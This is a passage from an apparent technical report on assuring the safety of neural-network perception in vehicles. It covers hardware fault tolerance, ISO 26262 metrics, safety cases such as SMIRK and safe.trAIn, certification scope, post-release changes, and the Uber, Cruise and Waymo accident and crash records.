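- **Control register:** The register may hold a memory address or the size of a layer. An error can make the chip read the wrong data, skip part of the calculation or stop responding.

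An activation that a fault has made very large dominates the sums in the next layer and affects later layers through them, so the final score can end up close to 0 or 1 regardless of the image. But many errors disappear on the way. A unit that outputs zero for negative sums removes errors that push its sum further below zero, and a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small group, which discards any errors in the other values. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) found that these two operations removed 84% of the faults injected into an image classifier before they reached its last layer.

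The truck's three-frame rule gives some protection against a wrong activation, which affects only one frame, but none against a wrong weight that makes the network miss people in all three.

### The ISO 26262 hardware metrics

ISO 26262 sets three targets for random hardware faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total fault rate that comes from faults that cannot directly cause a dangerous failure, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism covers them. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until a second one occurs, such as a broken comparator between two processors. It is the share of the remaining fault rate that comes from faults that are harmless or noticed in time. The third target limits the average rate of dangerous failures.

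| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B (recommended) | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a car's computer has 1,000 faults per billion hours, and 10% of them are dangerous. Built-in checks with 90% diagnostic coverage would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous faults and leave 10 per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, which just meets the ASIL D target. But the remaining dangerous faults use up the entire failure rate that ASIL D allows, leaving nothing for the sensors and brakes.

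The result is sensitive to the share of faults that change a network's output dangerously, here 10%. If 20% of the faults were dangerous, 20 per billion hours would remain and the single-point fault metric would fall to 98%. The developers would then need 95% coverage to get back to 10 per billion hours.

The warehouse truck's SIL 2 target is much looser, allowing 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours. The same computer would account for 1% of that limit. A camera network that misses one person in a thousand, and has to detect one person an hour, would fail a million times per billion hours. Hardware faults are therefore a minor problem for this truck compared with the network's own errors.

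### Whether networks tolerate soft errors

Clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have a low vulnerability to soft errors. One of its two sources, the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, had less reassuring results.

Li and colleagues flipped single bits in a simulated chip designed for neural networks and counted how often the top answer changed. For three of the four networks, at most 4.1% of the faults in any of the chip's buffers, which hold data for repeated use, changed the answer. For the fourth and smallest network, which sorts pictures into ten classes, 28% to 71% of faults did, depending on the buffer. They estimated that a single type of buffer could cause up to 87 wrong results per billion hours, although the limit they took from ISO 26262 was 10 for the whole chip.

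The number format also affected the error rate. For one classifier, faults in the calculating circuits caused 0.42 wrong results per billion hours with a 32-bit format that could represent very large numbers, but 0.002 with a 32-bit format that covered a smaller range more precisely. With the smaller range, a flipped bit cannot produce as large a value.

In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) say their work disproved the belief that neural networks are necessarily resilient, because a single soft error can cause a safety violation. Yet they also compile figures from that work and later studies, in which only about 0.1% to 1.6% of faults reached the output, and call these networks naturally highly resilient.

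The number of wrong results depends on how many faults occur as well as on the share of them that change the output. If 1% of faults change the output, a chip with 1,000 faults per billion hours produces 10 wrong results in that time, and a chip with 100,000 faults produces 1,000. A wrong result may also be harmless. If a truck's detector reports a person who isn't there, the truck stops, but if it reports a clear path when someone is there, the truck can injure them.

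The test method also affects the share. Injecting faults with software is convenient, but it often reaches only weights and activations. A particle beam can also hit the control logic of a real chip, although it is harder to tell which bit caused a given failure. The retrospective mentions beam experiments among the later work, but most of the figures it lists come from faults injected directly into the values that units output, so they provide little information about control registers. TR 5469's claim is therefore a reasonable starting point for some image classifiers, but developers need fault-injection results for their own network, number format and chip. The same clause suggests fault injection for this purpose.

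### Protections compared

The table compares the main protections. The figures for triplication, range restriction and selective duplication come from *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020), which introduced the range-restriction method, Ranger. For those three rows, coverage means the share of output-changing faults that the method deals with.

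| Protection | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flipped bit per memory word, but does not protect calculations | Typically 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data |
| Two processors in lockstep | Detects nearly any fault that makes them differ, but cannot tell which is right | A second processor and a comparator |
| Triplication with voting | 100% | 200% more computation |
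| Range restriction (Ranger) | 97% for image classifiers | 0.5% more computation |
| Selective duplication | About 60% | 30% more computation |

Error-correcting memory is the obvious way to protect weights because they stay in memory for so long, but Li and colleagues caution that it has a high overhead for the many small buffers inside a neural-network chip.

Processors in lockstep run the same instructions at the same time, and a comparator raises an alarm if their results differ. This is established practice for small controllers. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports that the certification body SGS-TÜV Saar certified one such processor to ASIL D in 2025. The processor combines lockstep with error-correcting memory and protection for its internal connections. Duplicating a large chip for neural networks costs much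 more, and a comparator that checks every intermediate value would also raise alarms for the many errors that later layers remove.

Ranger takes advantage of the fact that harmful soft errors usually produce very large values. It works in three steps:

1. Run the network on training images and record the largest activation in each layer.
2. Insert a limit at that value after the layer, and after certain later operations through which a large value could spread.
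3. In operation, replace any activation above the limit with the limit itself.

In one example, a bit flip changed a steering network's output from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger corrected it to 156.91, which is close enough to steer the car. Because Ranger corrects the result immediately, the computer does not have to repeat the calculation. Setting the excessive values to zero instead gave wrong results for three of five test images.

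Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. For two steering networks, the share of faults that caused large deviations fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, a smaller relative reduction of about 90%. A steering network must output a fairly exact number, whereas a classifier only needs to give the right answer the highest score. Tighter limits helped one steering network further but made it slightly less accurate when there was no fault.

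These unprotected shares are much higher than the 0.1% to 1.6% in the retrospective, partly because Chen and colleagues counted only faults that had already corrupted a value in the calculation. They assumed that error-correcting codes or similar checks protected the memory and excluded faults in control logic, so the 97% is not a diagnostic coverage for the whole chip.

This difference could decide whether a car meets its target. Suppose that 20 of the 100 dangerous faults per billion hours in the example computer are in control logic. If Ranger handles 97% of the other 80, about 2 of those remain along with all 20 control faults, for a total of about 22, more than twice the ASIL D limit. The developers could add a watchdog, a separate timer that stops the car or switches to a back-up if the chip fails to respond in time, but it would not detect a wrong answer that arrives on time.

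Combining several partial protections usually takes fewer resources than making one of them nearly perfect. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) argues that protecting only one layer, such as the hardware, uses too much power, space and time for most embedded systems. It recommends dividing the protection among the hardware, the system software and the application.

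The truck's developers could use error-correcting memory for the weights, Ranger for the activations, and a small lockstep processor to run the speed rules and supervise the camera network's chip. At ten frames per second, a network that needs 40 milliseconds per image has time to process each one twice, and the lockstep processor can stop the truck if the scores differ. This would catch most soft errors in the calculation, but not a corrupted weight, because both runs would use it. The lockstep processor could check for corrupted weights by regularly comparing their checksum with the one recorded when the developers froze them.

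## Making the safety case and having it assessed

The truck's developers have braking calculations, test results, fault-injection data and records of design reviews. None of these shows by itself that the truck is safe enough to use. A safety case combines them into an argument that somebody outside the team can check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, under which a case contains a top-level claim, a systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions.

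### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the camera network misses at most one person in 1,000". Its context is the conditions it applies to, such as indoor aisles and a top speed of 2 m/s. The evidence might be a report on staged encounters, and the argument would then be the reasons why staged encounters are a fair substitute for real ones. A doubt is a reason the claim could be false despite the evidence; for example, the volunteers in the test may have worn brighter clothes than the workers do.

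Many teams draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which splits the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, adds doubts, called defeaters, to the diagram. Developers must resolve each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also limits an argument to five kinds of step, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists.

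| Step | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Make an abstract claim concrete | "Safe around people" becomes "fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours" |
| Replace a claim with an equivalent one | "Detects workers" becomes "detects volunteers in staged encounters" |
| Break a claim into parts | Separate claims for the camera, radar, computer and brakes |
| Calculate | Two miss rates give the rate at which both channels miss |
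| Connect evidence to a claim | A test report supports a stated miss rate |

Replacement is probably the easiest step to get wrong, because the two claims sound similar. Assurance 2.0 requires a side claim to justify such steps. Here, the side claim is that the volunteers resemble the workers in every way that affects the network.

### A safety case for the warehouse truck

Suppose the truck has a camera network and a radar, and either can stop it. The safety case's top claim is that the truck has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours when it operates in the stated aisles at up to 2 m/s, with one person an hour in its path.

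| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. Detecting people 3.2 m away leaves room to stop | Braking tests with full loads | Somebody may step out from behind a rack closer than that |
| B. The camera network misses at most one person in 1,000 | 2,995 staged encounters without a miss | The volunteers may not resemble the workers |
| C. The radar misses at most one person in 1,000 | 2,995 staged encounters without a miss | The radar may miss people beside metal racks |
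| **D. The channels do not miss the same people (weakest link)** | A longer trial, in which the radar detected all 59 people whom the camera network missed | The channels may still share up to 5% of their misses |
| E. Computer faults add almost nothing | Fault injection, error-correcting memory, a lockstep processor | Some faults in control logic may go undetected |
| F. The truck stays within its stated conditions | Tests of the light sensor and the speed limiter | A condition that nobody listed may matter |

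Claim D is the weakest part of the case because its evidence falls far short of what the top claim needs. As calculated earlier, if the channels share 5% of their misses, both would miss one person in 20,000, which would not even meet SIL 1. The team could add a laser scanner that meets the whole target alone, so that the top claim no longer depends on claims B, C and D. It should not keep the top claim and describe the evidence for D as "strong".

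Even without such a gap, an assessor should be less confident in the top claim than in the claims below it. If each of the six lower claims is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true could be as low as 70%.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. An exception is the one for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that Markus Borg and colleagues at Swedish research institutes and engineering companies built for a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the system and the complete safety case for its learned component. The operational design domain is deliberately easy, limited to a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

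SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes on the latest camera image.
2. A YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK rejects the detection.
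4. Simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

The autoencoder is a run-time monitor, but its alarm prevents SMIRK from braking, whereas an alarm from the truck's monitor makes the truck stop. SMIRK's designers wanted to prevent "ghost braking" for objects that are not pedestrians, which their hazard analysis rated as potentially fatal. But a false alarm leaves a real pedestrian unprotected. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a false alarm on one frame can disable braking for that person.

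Engineers who had not developed the networks tested them on 208,884 images of people and shapes that were not in the training data. The people were a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
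| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

The system did not meet the last requirement in the table as written, although the verification team concluded that it met them all. The requirements section allows more than one miss in only 1% of five-image sequences, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. This discrepancy remained after the independent verification.

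The monitor reduced false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About half of the 330 were children whose position the detector had marked inaccurately, and Borg and colleagues point out that braking for them would have been right. The monitor therefore prevented fewer than 200 detections of objects that were not people but added more than 2,700 misses. The balance might be better on a real road, because a car passes far more non-pedestrian objects than this dataset contains.

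Nearly all the extra misses involved the construction worker, who was missed 2,600 times across all distances, up from 54. The training images showed three adults in casual or business clothes, so the monitor may have rejected the work clothes as unfamiliar. The paper calls children the most troublesome group, but the construction worker matters more for anyone who wants to reuse the design in a warehouse.

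The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK also passed another 25 runs with small random changes. Even if the scenarios had matched how often different conditions occur, 50 runs without a failure to brake would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The team instead chose the scenarios to cover different combinations of conditions.

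Borg and colleagues argue that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's restricted domain, but they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what somebody adds to it, so the network saw very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. In earlier work, some of the researchers had found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data management and deployment stages to change the most.

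Concerns about liability made the project's industrial partners so reluctant to be associated with safety claims that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. An assessor of a commercial product would need that record.

### safe.trAIn and driverless trains

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but on closed tracks. A regional train may meet people, fallen trees or landslides, and Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the German project safe.trAIn, that no product was available for fully automatic operation in such surroundings. The project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, dealt with detecting people and large obstacles on the track. Its partners set out to show how a safety case could work, not to complete one. They built a prototype perception system and tested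 it in a virtual environment, because test runs on working railways are difficult to arrange.

The researchers started from a list of known problems with AI, which they call safety concerns. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the steps for "lack of robustness":

1. Decide whether the concern applies to the train.
2. Break it into specific conditions, such as fog and heavy rain.
3. Set a requirement for each condition that is either met or not met.
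4. Measure the result, improve the system if it fails, and measure again.

Some concerns, such as poor design choices, have no natural measurement. For these choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring a certain number of independent experts to approve the reasons for each one. Numerical limits also depend on judgement, because it is often unclear how much a given score for the network affects the train's safety. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) criticises this subjectivity and notes that the method does not quantify the risk of the whole system.

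Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that existing methods were sufficient for many concerns, including inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data and lack of robustness. They say the same of explainability, but this is optimistic because some popular heat maps did poorly in tests that randomised the network's weights. The project could not show that other concerns were under control, including the gap between artificial and real images and unreliable behaviour in rare cases, and it did not address uncertainty in the model's predictions.

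These gaps are serious for a system tested in a virtual environment. Good results in the simulator provide little support for a claim about a real railway unless there is evidence that artificial images affect the network as real ones do.

VDE, one of the partners, says the work also led to two German specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and 99004 on operational design domains.

Another route to approval is to compare the system with a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that EU Regulation 402/2013 allows a simplified approach if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. Developers then need to know how well drivers detect obstacles, but little data existed. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times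 and distances to obstacles of different sizes and contrasts. These can serve as a benchmark for typical performance but not for rare failures, because even if drivers had noticed every obstacle, 711 trials would show only that they miss fewer than about 0.4%.

A separate project, AutomatedTrain, has run a real train without a driver. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented it in Berlin on 8 September 2026. The train prepares itself for service and travels to and from its parking place without passengers, at up to 40 km/h according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland. This shows that the technology is feasible, but it is not an approval to carry passengers.

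### Assurance 2.0 for a self-driving car

In 2025, researchers from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, they aimed to ensure that a safety case leaves nothing out. They divide the top claim into requirements, testing and operation after release, and these into 15 stages. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and how this has been checked. A full case would have at least 150 parts.

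The published example covers three of the 15 worksheets. In one, the claim that the right people plan the tests is supported by the test manager's CV and a report confirming that the manager is suitably qualified. This evidence is useful, but a qualified manager can still approve a bad test. None of the three worksheets contains a test result for the driving network, and none has a column for doubts, or "defeaters", although these are one of Assurance 2.0's main additions. The researchers acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are not enough to support an argument from complex evidence.

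They also did not test whether the method catches real faults. An experiment with planted faults, like the one suggested earlier for speed rules, could test this. A realistic fault to plant comes from SMIRK, where a limit of 1% in the requirements becomes 3% in the results. Some assessors would receive the case as a GSN diagram, some with defeaters added, and some only the underlying documents.

### Confirmation bias

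Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a team whose task is to argue that its product is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and read ambiguous results favourably. Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the 27-program experiment, has criticised GSN in particular. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* summarises her view that the notation organises an argument but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Teams also sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

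Bloomfield and Rushby respond by requiring developers to look for reasons the claim might be false. They want confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. This seems achievable for the truck's speed limiter, but hardly for its camera network, since a failure to detect someone in an unusual coat could overturn a claim about detecting people.

Defeaters also help only if someone thinks of the right ones. A team under pressure may list doubts it can easily answer. For SMIRK, the useful doubt would have been whether the monitor rejects real pedestrians, and which ones. The published tables contain the answer, but to find it, readers have to compare the rows for men with and without the monitor and know that the only man in the test data was the construction worker.

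Independent assessment is another safeguard, although assessors who see only what the developers give them can end up with the same bias. The truck's assessor could ask for the raw results, choose some of the staged encounters, and write a list of doubts before reading the team's list.

### What certificates cover

In May 2026, the chip design company Synopsys announced the first product certificate for ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, after an assessment by SGS TÜV Saar. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), the certificate covers a hardware block for MACsec, which protects Ethernet communication inside a vehicle. Although the block is not a learned model, it is relevant to AI because a neural network used for driving needs camera and radar data that arrive on time and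 unaltered.

The certificate could help a carmaker show that its network receives sound data, but not that the network interprets the data correctly. The same limit applies to the RISC-V processor that SGS-TÜV Saar certified to ASIL D in 2025. A buyer who sees "AI" and a safety standard in the same headline could easily think that either certificate covers more than it does. QuantPi's reported recognition by a notified body for machinery is more relevant to learned components, but it concerns test evidence and does not certify a particular safety function.

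Aviation regulators are still developing their guidance on AI, and *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrow functions that engineers can verify thoroughly.

A useful certificate states the exact function, the standard and its edition, the integrity level, the assessor and the conditions of use. For the truck, it might cover "stopping for people who stand, walk or kneel in its path, at up to 2 m/s in the stated light, SIL 2". It should also identify the version of the network's weights, because a certificate for one version provides no assurance about the next.

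### Changes after release

A safety case describes a particular version of a system in particular conditions. When either changes, the developers must decide which claims are still supported.

| Change to the truck | Claims to reopen | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights after retraining | B, D and E | Staged encounters, comparison with the radar, fault injection, monitor settings |
| New camera | B, D and F | The same tests with the new camera, and a check of the training data |
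| Top speed raised from 2 to 2.5 m/s | A, B, C, D and F | Braking tests and detection tests at 4.6 m instead of 3.2 m |
| Move to another warehouse | All except E | A new survey of light, floors and people, then tests on site |
| New program on a segregated computer that reads labels | None, if the segregation holds | Tests that it cannot disturb the safety function |

A regression test runs old test cases on the new version. For a neural network, the team should compare individual results as well as totals. The old and new versions could each miss 10 of 10,000 recorded people, but the ten missed by the new version could all be people the old one detected. If all ten are kneeling, the team should not release the new version. Each release also needs some new test data to avoid leakage.

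safe.trAIn's development process automates part of this work. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, software can generate much of the evidence whenever developers retrain a model, but experts still have to judge some of the results, and an independent assessor examines the safety case before the train enters service. They also mention shadow mode, in which a new function runs during normal operation without controlling the vehicle. The truck's developers could use this to compare two versions of the network in the same aisle. Cases where the versions disagree would show them which recordings to inspect, but a person whom both versions miss would remain hidden.

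After release, the team also has to watch for drift in the network's inputs and outputs. It should decide beforehand what result will reopen the safety case, for example two missed people in a monthly sample of 1,000 labelled encounters. If it waits for the figures, it will be tempted to explain them away. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for this phase in aviation is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

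The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before release, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service and needs additional oversight. Standards usually exclude learning AI from safety functions because it is hard to test a network that keeps changing. If the truck's network updated its weights every night, each version would meet only 24 people before it was replaced. Even if a version detected them all, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 12% of people, and it would already be out of use. Trucks that learned separately would also come to behave differently, so a test of one would be weak evidence about the others. Developers can still use experience from service by collecting images, retraining the network in the laboratory, and releasing the new version only after they have updated the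 safety case.

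## What accidents and operating records show

Developers write a safety case before they know how the system will behave over years of use. Automated cars have now driven far enough, and had enough accidents, that some design rules can be compared with what has happened on the road.

### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

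| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Switched between "stationary" and "driving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed that it was stationary, then that it was riding along the next lane |
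| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 50 m away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's own braking limits.

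Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

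The delay was probably less important than the earlier prediction errors. The software limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the brakes had instead applied the software's maximum force immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit the woman at less than 20 mph.

The car's built-in safety systems and its human operator could also have helped. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched them off whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for removing the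 second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking what the remaining one was doing.

| Layer | How it failed | What the standards would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Lost the woman's movement history | A search for functional insufficiencies, including people who cross away from crosswalks (ISO 21448) |
| Automatic braking | Waited, then braked gently | A hazard analysis of late braking as well as needless braking |
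| Factory emergency brake | Switched off | An analysis of the change, though not necessarily a second braking system |
| Operator | Looked away | Evidence that operators react in time, and an analysis of foreseeable misuse |

Neither of the main automotive standards strictly applied. ISO 26262 is for vehicles in series production, and ISO did not publish the first version of ISO 21448 until 2019. Even if they had applied, Uber could have justified the delay in writing, since needless hard braking is also dangerous. But a good assessor would have objected to Uber relying on the operator to cover for the prediction software, the delay and the missing factory brake all at once. The arrangement failed because that one person was distracted.

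After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking available and put a second operator back in the car.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

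Exponent found that, up to the impact, the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car hit her at 18.6 mph. It then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), as Smart Cities Dive reports.

Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind that second movement: the car did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains how they combined. The woman fell out of the lidar's view, and the car mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, so it pulled over. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next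 to the kerb.

A wide-angle camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car finally stopped. Fox Business reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her, and that Exponent found no fault in the sensors. An extra sensor therefore helps little if the software that chooses the car's response does not use the sensor's data.

The layer that responds to collisions failed. Standstill would have been the safe state here, but the car chose between stopping and pulling over using the same perception that had just lost track of the victim. A simpler rule would have been to stay put after any contact with a person until somebody had checked, whatever the type of collision. The drawback is that stationary cars block traffic. Smart Cities Dive notes that people had complained about stranded Cruise cars almost since the service began, and had accused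 them of obstructing emergency vehicles.

ISO 21448 had been a full standard for over a year by then. A thorough analysis under it should have covered what the car does when it loses sight of somebody it has just hit, but the standard would have left Cruise to choose the response. IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self driving taxi accident* quotes a usable criterion from the investigation report, which says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

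This evidence is less independent than the NTSB's. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and its report barely covers the dealings between the two, as Smith (2024) points out. Koopman's (2024) safety analysis relies mainly on the same two investigations. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because, according to the regulator, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

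### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the larger public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers and the data others need to repeat the analysis.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
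|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. For pedestrians, the figures are 7 and 93. For rear-end crashes, they are 88 and 169. This much smaller reduction is plausible because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

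The human figures come from police reports for the same areas, on surface streets only. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash figure, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this increase, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers an earlier period of 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

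The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. Because Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, they read each incident description and counted only the 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A ratio below 1 in the table means that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers.

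| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall 68% reduction is well established for those places and years. The last three intervals include 1, so Waymo's cars may have been no better than people in those types of crash. Waymo's newer figures for pedestrians and cyclists are based on more crashes and are more favourable, but no outside group has yet repeated the IIHS analysis on them. The IIHS researchers also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

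Critics object mainly to the comparison group. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so part of the difference may come from modern emergency braking, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. An insurance study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap, although both human groups include drunk and distracted drivers.

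About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody in them to injure. This lowers the number of injuries, but it cannot explain why there were fewer crashes of all kinds.

The record also provides little evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so it is unsurprising that Waymo had none. Waymo still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

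### Recalls and rare situations

A low average crash rate can coexist with a persistent fault in an uncommon situation. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights had gone out or the stop arm had folded back.

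Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Given how far the cars drive, NHTSA also thought it very likely that earlier incidents had gone unreported (Brady, 2025).

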